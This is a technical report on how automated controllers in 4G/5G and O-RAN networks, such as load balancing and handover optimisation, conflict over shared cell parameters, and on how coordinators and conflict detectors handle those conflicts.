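# Conflicts among automated controllers in mobile networks, and what they imply for AI agents that share authority

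## What is automated in a mobile network, and who gives the commands?

Controller conflicts in mobile networks arise when separate programs adjust the same radio equipment, each for its own goal, and undo one another's changes. Operators, researchers and standards bodies have studied these conflicts since about 2010. Since then, the software has gone from hand-written rules, mostly from one manufacturer, to machine-learned programs that may come from many companies at once. This history is therefore also relevant to what we can expect when AI agents share authority over one system.

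### Cells, load and handovers

A mobile network divides the area it covers into cells, each served by one set of antennas. A base station is the equipment, usually on a mast or a roof, that runs one or more cells. How far a cell reaches depends largely on two physical settings, its transmit power and its antenna tilt, which is the angle at which the antenna points towards the ground. More power carries the signal further but also adds interference in neighbouring cells. A steeper tilt shortens the cell's reach.

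Every cell has a limited amount of radio capacity, which it divides among its users in physical resource blocks (PRBs). In 4G, a PRB is a strip of spectrum 180 kHz wide, and a cell with a 20 MHz channel has 100 of them available at any instant. A phone with a poor signal needs more PRBs than a phone with a good one to reach the same data rate, so a cell's load depends on where its users are as well as how many there are. *Coordinating Handover Parameter Optimization and Load Balancing in LTE Self-Optimizing Networks* (Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues, 2011) measures load as the resources that all active users would need for their promised data rate, divided by the resources the cell has. This figure can exceed 100%, so it shows how overloaded a cell is, whereas the share of PRBs in use cannot go above 100%.

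Operators monitor many measured quantities, such as load, throughput and the share of dropped connections. These are called key performance indicators (KPIs). The settings that software can change are called parameters.

When a connected phone passes from one cell to another, the network performs a handover. The phone measures the signal of its serving cell and of the neighbours, and reports to the serving base station when a neighbour meets a certain condition. The base station then orders the move. In its simplest form the condition is:

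target signal + offset > serving signal + hysteresis

The hysteresis is a margin that keeps a phone from switching cells over a trivial difference. The offset is specific to a pair of cells and makes the target look stronger or weaker than it is, which shifts the border between them. The inequality must also hold continuously for a set period, called the time-to-trigger.

*3GPP TS 36.331 version 10.7.0 Release 10* (2012), the 4G signalling standard written by the industry body 3GPP and published by the European standards institute ETSI, gives the full version as Mn + Ofn + Ocn − Hys > Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off. Here n marks the neighbour and p the serving cell, M is the measured signal, Of is an offset for the frequency, Oc an offset for the cell and Off an offset for the rule itself. If both cells use the same frequency and Ocp and Off are zero, this reduces to the short form. The phone smooths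 its readings before it applies the test. Each new smoothed value is (1 − a) times the old one plus a times the latest reading, where a = 1/2^(k/4) and the network sets k. At k = 4, the latest reading counts for half of the new value.

Suppose a phone receives its serving cell at −95 dBm and a neighbour at −96 dBm, with a hysteresis of 2 dB. (The scale is logarithmic, so −95 is stronger than −96, and a difference of 3 dB is a factor of two in power.) With an offset of 0, the left side is −96 and the right side is −93, so the phone stays. If the offset is raised to 4 dB, the left side becomes −92, which exceeds −93. If that lasts for the time-to-trigger, the phone moves to the weaker cell, although no radio signal has changed. It does not then move straight back, even with an offset of zero in that direction. The old cell is now the neighbour, and its −95 is 1 dB short of the −96 + 2 = −94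 it would have to exceed.

The first equation in Lobinger and colleagues' paper swaps the two cells, putting the offset on the serving cell's side and the hysteresis on the target's. As printed, with no offset and a hysteresis of 2 dB, it would let a phone leave a cell at −80 dBm for one at −110 dBm, because −80 is greater than −108. The paper's text and its drawing of the signal curves give the correct rule, which matches ETSI's. The worked case above gives the same result under either version.

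When a controller changes an offset, it moves the border for every phone nearby rather than instructing phones individually. 3GPP's *5.5 Measurements*, the later Release 17 text on the same subject, rules out giving a phone two sets of offsets for one ordinary 4G frequency, so two controllers cannot each keep a separate value for the border.

### Closed loops and the controllers that run them

Engineers used to tune these parameters by hand. This was slow because every base station has hundreds of them, and some adjustments have to happen faster than a person can make them. Controllers now do this tuning. In this report, a controller is any automated function that reads network measurements and changes a setting to pursue its own goal. It works in a closed loop: it measures a result, compares it with the goal, changes the setting and measures again. A timer that switches a cell off at midnight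 is also automated, but it isn't a closed loop because it doesn't respond to measurements.

The handover optimiser of Lobinger and colleagues, for example, tracks three ratios in each cell: radio links that fail, handovers that fail, and "ping-pong" handovers, in which a phone returns to its old cell within a short time. It adds these into a score, with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 respectively. Every 60 seconds it compares the current score with the previous one and steps to another pair of hysteresis and time-to-trigger values from a fixed list, reversing direction if the last step made the score worse. Each cell does this independently. The method attributes every change in the score to the optimiser's own last step, which is reasonable only as long as nothing else is moving the same cell border.

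Their load balancer works on a much shorter cycle of one second. When a cell's computed load shows that it is overloaded, the balancer first changes the offsets towards less loaded neighbours, within a range of 0 to 10 dB, and then orders the affected phones to move to those neighbours. The phones do not switch straight back, because the border between the cells has already moved.

Coverage and energy use have controllers of their own. The four that recur throughout the literature are these:

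| Controller | Goal | Parameters it usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing (MLB in the standards) | Move users from crowded cells to emptier neighbours | Handover offset |
| Handover optimisation (MRO, or HPO in some papers) | Fewer failed and needless handovers | Hysteresis, time-to-trigger; in some designs the offset |
| Coverage and capacity optimisation (CCO) | A usable signal across the area, with little interference | Transmit power, antenna tilt |
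| Energy saving (ES) | Lower electricity use | Transmit power; whether a cell is on at all |

The right-hand column already has overlaps in it, and the controllers do clash.

### From written rules to learned policies to an open market

*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, sorts the history into three architectures. The oldest is the self-organising network (SON), which 3GPP introduced with 4G. Its controllers, called SON functions, follow rules written by engineers and run either inside the base stations or in a central management system. According to the survey, a single vendor implements all of them, so one company can list every interaction in advance and design around it. This is a fair description of functions inside one maker's base station, but 3GPP wanted SON to work across manufacturers from the start,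 and centralised SON often came from third parties because it had to handle several makers' base stations.

Cognitive functions came next. They replace the written rules with learned policies, for instance through reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and reward. A single vendor still supplies the functions, and a central component mediates between them. But the relation between a function's parameters and its KPI is now learned in training, and Wadud and colleagues point out that designers therefore cannot catalogue the interactions beforehand. They add that functions trained independently may each learn a policy that makes sense on its own but works poorly alongside the others. So some of the opacity that people blame on open, multi-vendor networks arrived earlier, with learned policies.

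The third architecture is O-RAN, an open design for radio access networks that the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, specifies. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) describes how it splits the base station into a central unit, a distributed unit and a radio unit, with open interfaces that carry measurements out of these units and control actions into them. The controllers are goal-pursuing programs that run on two platforms, though each platform is itself called a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC). Programs on the faster platform are called xApps, those on the slower platform are called rApps, and any company may write either.

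It is unclear how many controllers run side by side in one operator's network. Wadud and colleagues cite a platform design sized for "potentially hundreds of xApps", a directory in which the equipment maker Ericsson advertises hundreds of rApps, and analysts who count more than 50 vendors. These figures describe what a platform could support and what the market offers, so the number running together in one network could be far smaller.

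### The path of a command

ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), which reproduces the O-RAN Alliance's own specification, arranges the control loops by speed:

| Where the loop runs | Typical loop time | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time RIC (rApps) | 1 second or more | Setting policies for an area |
| Near-real-time RIC (xApps) | About 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Steering phones between cells |
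| Inside the base station | Can be below 10 milliseconds | Assigning PRBs to phones |

All of these loops run at the same time. ETSI adds that, for any given use, a stable solution requires the loop in the slower tier to take "significantly longer" than the loop beneath it, but the document does not specify how much longer. Some researchers have also proposed small applications, called dApps, for the fastest tier.

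Commands pass between the tiers through named interfaces. The A1 interface links the two RICs and mainly carries policies down to the near-real-time RIC. Under ETSI's *A1 interface* (2025), a policy states goals "but not how to accomplish those goals". It is temporary, disappears if the near-real-time RIC restarts, and overrides the standing configuration while it lasts. A1 also carries background information that the near-real-time RIC could not gather itself, and messages about training machine-learning models.

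E2 links the near-real-time RIC to the base stations. *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (2023) describes it as closing the control loop, with the RIC sending control and policy to the base station and receiving feedback. Where a base station exposes a function over E2, the RIC may monitor that function, steer it by policy or override it. ETSI requires the base station to keep providing service if the RIC fails, with some loss of optimisation, so the base station can run without the xApps.

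ETSI illustrates A1 with a case in which the non-real-time RIC detects that an area has too little capacity to meet the service agreement for every user in some class. It sends the near-real-time RIC a policy that temporarily changes the quality targets for some of those users. An xApp there might respond by changing a handover offset, which it sends over E2 to the base station. The base station passes the new offset to the phones as part of their measurement instructions. The phones apply it, and the base station hands over those that report that a neighbouring cell now qualifies. The base station's scheduler reassigns PRBs every few milliseconds throughout this process.

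An rApp can also change a base station's configuration through O1, the management interface, without involving an xApp. Each base station node connects to only one near-real-time RIC, so that platform can monitor every xApp's commands to the node, but changes made over O1 do not pass through it.

### Why the controllers come separately, and what the operator can see

Lobinger and colleagues, who were working on both load balancing and handover optimisation, considered merging the two functions into one program. The merged program could settle the competing interests internally, and nobody would have to define interfaces between the parts. The team rejected the idea on engineering grounds, because complexity grows quickly when there are many functions to merge and because each function becomes much harder to improve inside a larger program.

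O-RAN adds a commercial reason, which is that operators want to buy from competing suppliers rather than depend on a few large ones. More contributors may also speed up development. As a result, xApps from different suppliers are usually trained separately. A company training an xApp ordinarily has no access to its rivals' xApps and cannot know which of them an operator will install, so it has to train against a network in which the other controllers are left out or guessed at.

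The operator can log the commands that cross the interfaces and the KPIs that follow. It generally cannot inspect the policy a vendor's controller has learned, or predict from the code what the controller will do in a network state it has not encountered. Wadud and colleagues call these multi-vendor controllers black boxes and rate an operator's ability to enforce a resolution of conflicts between them as low, because the operator has to intercept their commands at E2 or A1.

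When the non-real-time RIC issues a policy over A1, the near-real-time RIC reports back whether the policy is in force. ETSI's specification states that A1 does not carry information about whether the policy is achieving its goal. The non-real-time RIC has to estimate that from the network measurements that arrive over O1, which also reflect everything else that was acting on the same cells at the time.

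## What happens when two sound controllers share one cell?

Load balancing and handover optimisation both shift the border between cells, so either controller can cancel the other's change without touching the other's parameter. In the earlier example, a phone left its serving cell (−95 dBm) for a slightly weaker neighbour (−96 dBm) because a 4 dB offset raised the left side of the handover condition to −92, above the −93 on the right. Suppose a load balancer had set that offset because the serving cell was overloaded.

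Now suppose the handover optimiser registers too many failed handovers in the overloaded cell and raises its hysteresis from 2 to 4 dB. The right side goes up to −91. The next phone with the same readings stays, because −92 does not exceed −91. Rearranging the condition shows why. A phone leaves when:

target signal − serving signal > hysteresis − offset

The balancer sets the offset and the optimiser sets the hysteresis, but the phones respond only to the margin, which is the hysteresis minus the offset. The margin was 2 dB at the start, −2 dB after the balancer's change and 0 dB after the optimiser's. The neighbouring cell is 1 dB weaker than the serving cell, so of these margins only −2 dB lets the phone switch to it. The balancer could restore that margin by raising the offset to 6 dB, and the optimiser could then raise the hysteresis again.

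Lobinger and colleagues point out that a phone that has left an overloaded cell can become trapped if it returns in a ping-pong handover, because the raised hysteresis then holds it there. Raising the hysteresis does not by itself cause the phone to return. The interaction can also be helpful, since an optimiser that lowers the hysteresis makes it easier for users to leave.

This is an indirect conflict, in which two controllers change different parameters that affect the same function. But according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), the rule-based handover optimisers in commercial 4G networks adjust the offset, the same parameter that the load balancer changes.

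### Each controller by itself

The best-documented early experiment on this pair comes from SOCRATES, an EU-funded project on self-organising 4G networks that ran from 2008 to 2010 and involved industry and universities. Bandh (2011), in *The SOCRATES SON-Function Coordination Concept*, credits the project as the first to identify the need to coordinate such functions. SOCRATES validated its work by simulation, according to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database.

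The SOCRATES researchers had first tested the two controllers separately. *Load Balancing in Downlink LTE Self-Optimizing Networks* (Lobinger, Stefanski and colleagues, 2010) describes how the balancer chooses an offset. The balancer raises a trial offset in steps and predicts how much load the arriving users would add to each neighbour. If the neighbour has capacity for them, the balancer adopts that offset. It stops when the crowded cell is no longer overloaded, when the offset reaches its maximum or when the neighbours are full.

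The paper measures success by the number of unsatisfied users, meaning those who do not get their promised data rate. The simulation calculates this number from the load. A cell with M users and a load of ρ, where ρ is above 1, has M × (1 − 1/ρ) unsatisfied users. For example, 20 users in a cell at 125% load give 20 × (1 − 0.8) = 4. In a network of 36 irregular cells with a moving crowd of 40 people, load balancing reduced the average number of unsatisfied users from 9.8 to 4.5. With a crowd of 60, the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 23.1 to 17.4, because the gain depends on spare capacity in neighbouring cells. The paper reports nothing about failed handovers.

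The handover optimiser also did well alone. *Weighted performance based handover parameter optimization in LTE*, by Jansen, Balan and colleagues, tested it on a similar irregular network. The optimiser significantly reduced radio link failures and handover failures. Ping-pong handovers increased, which the team accepted because it had given them the lowest priority. The allowed settings lie on a line along which hysteresis and time-to-trigger rise together, and the optimiser keeps stepping forwards or back along this line unless its score is exactly zero.

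### Both at once, and a cell that never settled

For the combined experiment, Lobinger and colleagues simulated 20 minutes of traffic in 36 cells. Each cell had 14 background users, and a crowd of 50 more crossed the network from cell 27 to cell 13, for a total of 554 users. Everyone moved at 30 km/h and needed 256 kbit/s. The load balancer acted every second and the handover optimiser every 60 seconds, so the optimiser could make about 20 decisions, and the balancer could change the offsets 60 times between one decision and the next.

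Cell 6 lay close to the crowd's path and took in users from overloaded neighbours. When only the handover optimiser was running, ping-pong handovers appeared there after about 370 seconds. The optimiser adjusted the hysteresis, and the ping-pongs stopped within two of its periods. When the load balancer was running too, radio links in the cell began to fail, which triggered the optimiser much earlier. It did not get the problem under control, and the hysteresis kept changing until the end of the simulation, even after the crowd had left the area. The balancer was active in cell 6 for only part of the run, but handover performance there was worse throughout.

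The likely reason is that the optimiser attributes every change in its score to its own last step. If the balancer has moved the border since that step, the optimiser may then search in the wrong direction. Without the balancer, the optimiser reached a score of zero in cell 6 and stopped. With the balancer running, link failures continued, so the score stayed above zero and the optimiser kept searching.

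Sparse data may have contributed to the oscillation. Jansen and colleagues warn that when a short interval contains only a few handovers, one extra link failure can distort the ratio. They used an interval of 120 seconds, while the combined experiment used 60. But the optimiser settled in cell 6 at 60 seconds when it ran alone, so the short interval cannot be the whole explanation.

Moysen, García-Lozano and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict Resolution in Mobile Networks*, call the extreme case an "endless loop". The balancer pushes users out of a crowded cell, some of them lose their connection or bounce back, the optimiser reverses the change, the cell is still crowded, and the balancer starts again. Their simulations ran the two controllers independently, so they describe the mechanism but did not measure such a loop. The hysteresis record from cell 6 is better evidence, though it covers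 one cell in one scenario.

### The coordinator's three rules

Lobinger and colleagues added what the SON literature calls a coordinator, a component above the two controllers that decides which of their changes may take effect. It left both algorithms unchanged, gave them the same statistics and used three rules to limit what they could do.

Under one rule, the coordinator reduces a cell's offsets or switches load balancing off for a time if the cell's handover figures have got significantly worse since the last observation period. The paper suggests a trigger of 10% for the failure ratios, steps of 2 dB and a duration of a tenth of the optimiser's observation window, which would be six seconds. In the worked case, cutting the offset from 4 to 2 dB would be enough to keep the phone in the crowded cell, since −94 does not exceed −93.

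Another rule bars the optimiser from counteracting the balancer when load balancing has been active for more than a set share of the last observation period, for example 10%. The optimiser then may not raise the hysteresis in the overloaded cell, which would keep users in, or lower it in the cells that receive them, which would send users back. In the worked case, this blocks the step from 2 to 4 dB, so phones at that spot can still leave.

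The remaining rule is for emergencies. The coordinator compares short-term changes in the KPIs with their long-term average. After an abnormal jump, it cancels all the offset changes and switches the load balancer off for the next few periods. It does not check which controller caused the jump. The researchers presume it was the load balancer, whose changes are more frequent and more drastic.

Two of the rules restrain load balancing and one restrains handover optimisation. The paper reports only one result for the whole coordinator, so it doesn't show how much each rule contributed.

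### The results, and a probable misprint

The table shows averages over the 20 minutes. The last column is the optimiser's weighted score, calculated here from the other columns; lower is better.

| Controllers running | Unsatisfied users | Ping-pong handovers (% of handovers) | Failed handovers (% of handovers) | Radio link failures (% of active calls) | Handover score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
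| Neither | 8.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 19.25 |
| Handover optimisation only | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 12.70 |
| Load balancing only | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 16.7 | 37.35 |
| Both, uncoordinated | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 (printed as 10) | 9.6 | 21.95 |
| Both, coordinated | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 15.35 |

The paper prints the share of failed handovers for the uncoordinated pair as 10, which is probably a misprint for 1.0. The optimiser's score weights failed handovers by 1, ping-pongs by 0.5 and link failures by 2, so the reference score, with neither controller running, is 1.2 + 0.25 + 17.8 = 19.25. According to the paper's text, the uncoordinated pair scores about 15% higher. A failure ratio of 10 would give 10 + 1.75 + 19.2 = 30.95, which is 61% higher, while a ratio of 1.0 gives 21.95, which is 14% higher. The same formula gives load balancing alone a score 94% above the reference, close to the paper's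 "roughly by 90%".

With a figure of 1.0, coordination left failed handovers unchanged and helped only by reducing radio link failures. Reading the figure as 10 would make it look as if coordination had cut failed handovers by nine tenths.

Load balancing alone reduced unsatisfied users by 78% and nearly doubled radio link failures. Adding the handover optimiser without coordination removed most of the extra link failures and did no visible harm to load balancing. (The paper gives no measure of spread, so the difference between 1.8 and 1.6 unsatisfied users may mean nothing.) But the link failure rate was still 9.6%, compared with 8.9% with neither controller and 5.6% with the optimiser alone. The conflict therefore cancelled the optimiser's benefit but not the balancer's. One plausible reason is that the balancer needs only a second to correct a border that hinders load balancing, while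 the optimiser has to wait a minute to make its own corrections.

Coordination cut link failures from 9.6% to 6.0%, but unsatisfied users doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 and ping-pong handovers rose to 4.7%, the highest figure of the five. The coordinated pair is clearly better than no automation on both main measures, but it has more unsatisfied users than load balancing alone and slightly more link failures than handover optimisation alone. The averages therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that combining the strengths of both algorithms beats using a single one. The abstract more carefully calls the gain "localized" in time and area. Some of the shortfall may come from the settling-in period, since after about 400 seconds the coordinated network matched the standalone controllers on everything except ping-pongs.

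Whether this trade-off was good depends on how an operator ranks dropped connections against slow ones. The operator can't judge the trade-off from the handover score, because the score doesn't include unsatisfied users.

### Later studies of the same pair

Mwanje (2015), in *Coordinating Coupled Self-Organized Network Functions in Cellular Radio Networks*, repeated the test with controllers that learn by trial and reward. Load balancing, running alone, cut unsatisfied users by 67% when people moved at 30 km/h and by 93% at 3 km/h, but it again made handovers worse. A weighted score of handover problems more than doubled at every speed he tried. Most of the increase came from handovers that happened too early, into cells that could not hold the connection. The relative increase was largest at walking pace, partly because there had been almost no handover problems at that speed to begin with.

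When both learned controllers ran without coordination, each did less well on its own goal than it had alone, a worse result than in SOCRATES. Mwanje attributes this to the fact that each controller's reward reflects the other's actions as well as its own, so both learn to prefer actions that are not the best. The problem persisted after the learning period. The longest learning time was about 16,000 seconds, and the comparison used the last 4,000 seconds of a 30,000-second simulation. He then tried coordination schemes, discussed in a later section, which produced better compromises but did not restore the standalone results.

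Mwanje also found that part of the conflict comes from how the optimiser's goal weights ping-pongs, early failures and late failures. When he raised the weight on late failures from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowered the other two, the best hysteresis fell from 2.0 to 1.5 dB. Users at the edge of the crowded cell then left sooner, and fewer users were unsatisfied. So an operator may be able to reduce the conflict by changing one controller's weights before adding a coordinator.

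In O-RAN, the same two functions run as xApps. *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) simulates them for 200 seconds under a simple arbiter. The operator gives one xApp priority. When the other sends a conflicting command, the arbiter rejects the command and blocks that xApp for a cooldown period.

| | No coordination | Load balancing has priority | Handover optimisation has priority |
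|---|---|---|---|
| Mean user satisfaction | 63.27% | 63.02% | 65.50% |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
| Radio link failures | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| All handovers | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Ping-pong handovers | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |

The arbiter's gains were small. When handover optimisation had priority, satisfaction rose by about two percentage points and ping-pongs fell by 3%. According to the abstract, radio link failures also fell significantly, but there were 204 without the arbiter, 204 when handover optimisation had priority, and 217 when load balancing had priority. Ping-pongs made up about 60% of handovers in all three cases, so most of them must have had causes that this arbiter did not remove.

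*Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023) reports a larger simulation by the same researchers, with 19 base stations, 380 users and 1,000 seconds of network time. Giving priority to handover optimisation reduced handovers by over 7% but increased blocked calls. Giving priority to load balancing reduced blocked calls by over 7% but increased radio link failures and handovers. As in SOCRATES, improving the result for one goal worsened it for the other. Neither of these simulations includes a run with one controller or none, so they can compare ways of settling the conflict but cannot show how much harm it caused.

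This pair may also conflict more severely than most. In *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) simulated four xApps together and scored the severity of the conflict in each pair from 0 to 1. Handover optimisation with load balancing scored highest, at 0.241, and load balancing with energy saving scored lowest, at 0.018. The SOCRATES figures are therefore a poor guide to how badly two arbitrary controllers would conflict.

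### Would one merged controller be better?

Merging the two functions would let one program set hysteresis and offset together, so it would no longer misattribute the effects of one to the other. Lobinger and colleagues accepted that this could work for some combinations, but objected that merging increases complexity and makes single functions harder to improve. These objections are engineering judgements unsupported by measurements, because they did not build a merged version to compare.

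Counting pairs of functions supports the worry about complexity. The nine functions that SOCRATES selected as representative form 36 pairs, and a tenth would add nine more. But a coordinator faces much of the same growth. The rule against counteracting moves works only because its designers knew that hysteresis and offset shift the same border, and another pair of controllers would need its own rule. Bandh similarly criticized the wider SOCRATES framework, because its coordinator has to estimate the effect of each requested change, which the controller has already done, and engineers have to adapt the coordinator whenever they add a function. He doubted that it would scale to thousands of running functions. The project's published case studies did not settle the matter, because as far as he could tell they implemented only a small fraction of the design.

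The objection about improving single functions is stronger. In the SOCRATES experiment, the coordinator worked without any change to the two algorithms, so a team could replace one without changing the other. An operator that buys controllers from competing vendors has to coordinate them as separate programs, because it can't merge them without their code.

Merging controllers also has limits. Moysen and colleagues used a single program, close to a small merged controller, to search for handover settings that served both goals in a simulated network of six cells with three parameters each. The search produced a range of best compromises, along which fewer link failures and ping-pongs meant poorer average signal quality. The operator still had to choose among them, which in this test meant setting limits such as fewer than 1% link failures and fewer than 1% ping-pongs.

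## What kinds of conflict arise, and which can be detected before they do harm?

The SOCRATES coordinator's designers knew in advance that hysteresis and offset move the same border, so the coordinator did not have to detect anything. An operator that runs controllers from several vendors often lacks such knowledge. How much the operator knows largely determines whether software can stop a conflict in time or only register the damage. The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict: direct, indirect and implicit.

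### Three types of conflict

In a direct conflict, two controllers request different values for the same parameter. Adamczyk and Kliks give the example of an xApp that assigns a phone to one cell just before another xApp assigns it to a different cell. Only the later command has a lasting effect, and the first xApp may then misjudge the effect of its own command. Wadud and colleagues add in their survey that a controller whose setting has been overwritten will try again in its next cycle, so the conflict keeps recurring.

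An indirect conflict involves different parameters that are known to affect the same function or KPI, such as hysteresis and offset. Antenna tilt and offset can also conflict this way because both move the handover border. The border can then swing back and forth as the xApps controlling them react to each other.

In an implicit conflict, one controller harms another's KPI through a link nobody had recorded. In the survey's example, an energy-saving xApp switches off one of a cell's carriers, the blocks of spectrum on which the cell transmits. The cell then has fewer PRBs, so it becomes congested and throughput falls. A quality-of-service xApp, which is supposed to protect throughput, gets worse results but no data showing the cause.

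Any radio engineer could have predicted that clash, but it counts as implicit until the operator records that carriers affect throughput. It then counts as indirect. Because the type depends on what has been recorded, an operator can turn implicit conflicts into indirect ones by recording more of these effects.

Researchers do not all separate indirect from implicit conflicts this way. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) says the Alliance's definitions make the difference hard to understand. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues, 2024) calls a conflict implicit when one controller's change alters a KPI that prompts another controller to act, whether or not anyone had recorded the link. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues,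 2025) applies the term only when one parameter influences another, as when a cell's bandwidth limits its number of PRBs. Detection rates for "implicit conflicts" are therefore not comparable from paper to paper.

### How the older SON classes fit

SON researchers had their own vocabulary well before O-RAN. The survey treats a 2015 classification by Lateef, Imran and colleagues as the basis for later models. It used a matrix of SON functions and parameters to identify which functions might clash, and it distinguished conflicts over parameters from conflicts over KPIs. Wadud and colleagues map these classes, and those of later architectures, onto the three types:

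| Earlier term | Where researchers used it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter conflict | SON functions | Direct |
| KPI or objective conflict | SON functions | Indirect if the link is known, otherwise implicit |
| Configuration conflict | Cognitive functions | Direct |
| Characteristic conflict (a modelled dependency connects two functions' settings) | Cognitive functions | Indirect |
| Measurement or logical-dependency conflict | Cognitive functions | Indirect if the model contains the chain, otherwise implicit |
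| Temporal conflict | rApps | A condition on any of the three |

The SON classes depend only on what the controllers share, a parameter or a KPI. The O-RAN types also depend on whether anyone knew about the connection, so they divide the SON class of KPI conflicts into two.

### Timing and scope

The last row of the table concerns controllers that act before the network has settled after an earlier change. Wadud and colleagues do not count this as a fourth type, because timing determines when a conflict of any type appears. For example, two different requests for one parameter do no harm if the first setting has served its purpose by the time the second request arrives.

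Conflicts also differ in scope. Most research deals with conflicts inside one RIC, between two xApps or two rApps. Conflicts can also arise between two near-real-time RICs that control neighbouring cells. Adamczyk and Kliks describe a phone that bounces between two cells because their RICs give contradictory commands. Conflicts between tiers arise when an xApp acts against a policy from the non-real-time RIC, which can happen before the responsible rApp next updates that policy. According to the survey, SON had no conflicts between RICs or between tiers. This seems too strong for conflicts between tiers, since SON functions ran both inside base stations and in central management systems.

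The wider a conflict's scope, the less of it a single detector can observe. A detector in the near-real-time RIC can check every xApp command, but an rApp's changes over O1 bypass it, so it could miss even a direct conflict between an xApp and an rApp. *Challenges for conflict mitigation in O-RAN's RAN Intelligent Controllers* (Adamczyk, 2023) notes that some controllers may not be built to report their decisions or internal state. The paper proposes that each near-real-time RIC report its conflict handling to the non-real-time RIC, which would pass the information on to the others. The proposal is untested, so it is unclear whether the information would arrive in time.

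### Checks before a command takes effect

Adamczyk and Kliks designed a separate detector for each type of conflict. Their design requires the near-real-time RIC to route every xApp command through a checking component before it reaches the base station. This delays every command, and although they say the checks must be quick, they report no timings.

For each command, the direct detector stores the time, the xApp that sent it, its target (a phone, cell or connection), the parameters it changes and the xApp's estimate of how long it will last. When a new command arrives, the detector compares it with all commands still in force. If one of them has the same target and changes at least one of the same parameters, the detector passes both commands to the arbiter. The published rule doesn't compare the requested values, so the detector would also report a conflict when two xApps request the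 same setting.

The indirect detector needs a table of parameter groups, which are sets of parameters that influence the same part of the network's operation. The detector looks up the group of the parameter in the new command, then searches for recent commands that changed anything in that group.

Suppose one group contains the offset, the hysteresis and the antenna tilt. Handover optimisation raises a cell's hysteresis for 60 seconds, and 20 seconds later load balancing tries to raise the offset in the same cell. The direct detector finds nothing because the two commands change different parameters, but the indirect detector flags them because both parameters are in the same group. The arbiter can then hold back the second command.

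A parameter group does not indicate whether two changes oppose each other, so the detector would also report helpful pairs, such as a lower hysteresis and a higher offset in a crowded cell. The groups can come from the operator, from standards or from learning during operation. They also need to be kept up to date, and Adamczyk warns that manual updates are slow and error-prone in a large network where xApps and rApps are added and removed.

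### Alarms after the damage

Adamczyk and Kliks detect implicit conflicts, which can't be looked up in a table, by monitoring the KPIs that base stations report. When a KPI drops significantly, the detector looks for parameters and groups that xApps have changed recently. If it finds a correlation, it adds one to a counter for those changes, and it reports a conflict to the arbiter when a counter passes a set threshold. With any threshold above one, users have to experience the drop more than once before the detector reports it. Their simulation of 19 base stations ran only the direct and indirect detectors, so it doesn't show how well this one works.

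*Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN* (2023) proposes a simpler rule that handles all three types after a KPI has left its permitted range. If the most recently changed parameter belongs to a group, the conflict is indirect. If it doesn't, but any xApp had also changed that parameter shortly before, the conflict is direct. Everything else counts as implicit.

This order of questions leads to some wrong labels. Two xApps that set the handover offset to different values are in direct conflict, but the rule labels the conflict indirect if the offset belongs to a group. An xApp that changes its own ungrouped parameter twice can appear to be in direct conflict with itself. The larger problem is that the rule assumes the latest change caused the drop. If a football crowd causes the drop just after an xApp adjusts an ungrouped parameter, the rule reports an implicit conflict where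 there is none.

### The conflict graph

Researchers combine all this information in a conflict graph. Its nodes are controllers, parameters and KPIs. A link from a controller to a parameter means that the controller can change it, a link from a parameter to a KPI means that the parameter affects it, and a link from a KPI to a controller means that the controller monitors it. Here is a simplified graph for three controllers, in which each row is one path from left to right:

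| Controller | Parameter it changes | KPI affected | Controller that monitors the KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Transmit power | Signal strength | Coverage |
| Energy saving | Transmit power | Energy use | Energy saving |
| Energy saving | Carrier on or off | Throughput | Quality of service |
| Quality of service | Share of PRBs | Throughput | Quality of service |

Zolghadr and colleagues define each type of conflict as a pattern in such a graph. The coverage and energy-saving controllers both link to transmit power, which is a direct conflict. The energy-saving and quality-of-service controllers change different parameters that affect throughput, which is an indirect conflict. The energy-saving controller also changes a KPI that the quality-of-service controller monitors and acts on, so the pair also fits the definition of an implicit conflict.

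If the link from the carrier to throughput is missing, both patterns disappear, and the graph shows no conflict between energy saving and quality of service. Links like this one, between a parameter and a KPI, are hard to obtain because they can depend on traffic, location and other conditions, and no platform has a list of them. Links to and from controllers are available from the RIC platform because an xApp has to subscribe to the parameters it changes and the KPIs it reads, although a subscription does not prove that the xApp uses the KPI.

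Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz calculate that 20 xApps adjusting five shared parameters already produce about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval. A computer can search a table of that size quickly, but filling it with correct entries is harder. Some entries could come from tests before installation (discussed in a later section), and others might come from data.

### Learning the missing links

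Zolghadr and colleagues tried to recover the links between parameters and KPIs from measurements alone. They tested the method on an artificial network with four xApps, seven parameters and four KPIs, in which equations determined every KPI. Two of the equations were:

K1 = 0.5 × exp(−(P1 + 50)² / (2 × P2)²)

K2 = exp(−(P1 − 50)² / (2 × P3)²)

K1 was highest when parameter P1 was −50 and K2 was highest when P1 was +50, so no value of P1 maximized both KPIs. A third KPI depended on K1, so P1 also affected it indirectly. The researchers drew random parameter values and calculated the KPIs from them.

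They then trained a graph neural network, which describes each item in a graph partly through its neighbours. Each item was one moment in time, with its 11 parameter and KPI values, and its neighbours were the moments before and after. They then calculated the correlations between the learned versions of the 11 quantities, kept every link with a correlation above 0.5, and added the known subscriptions.

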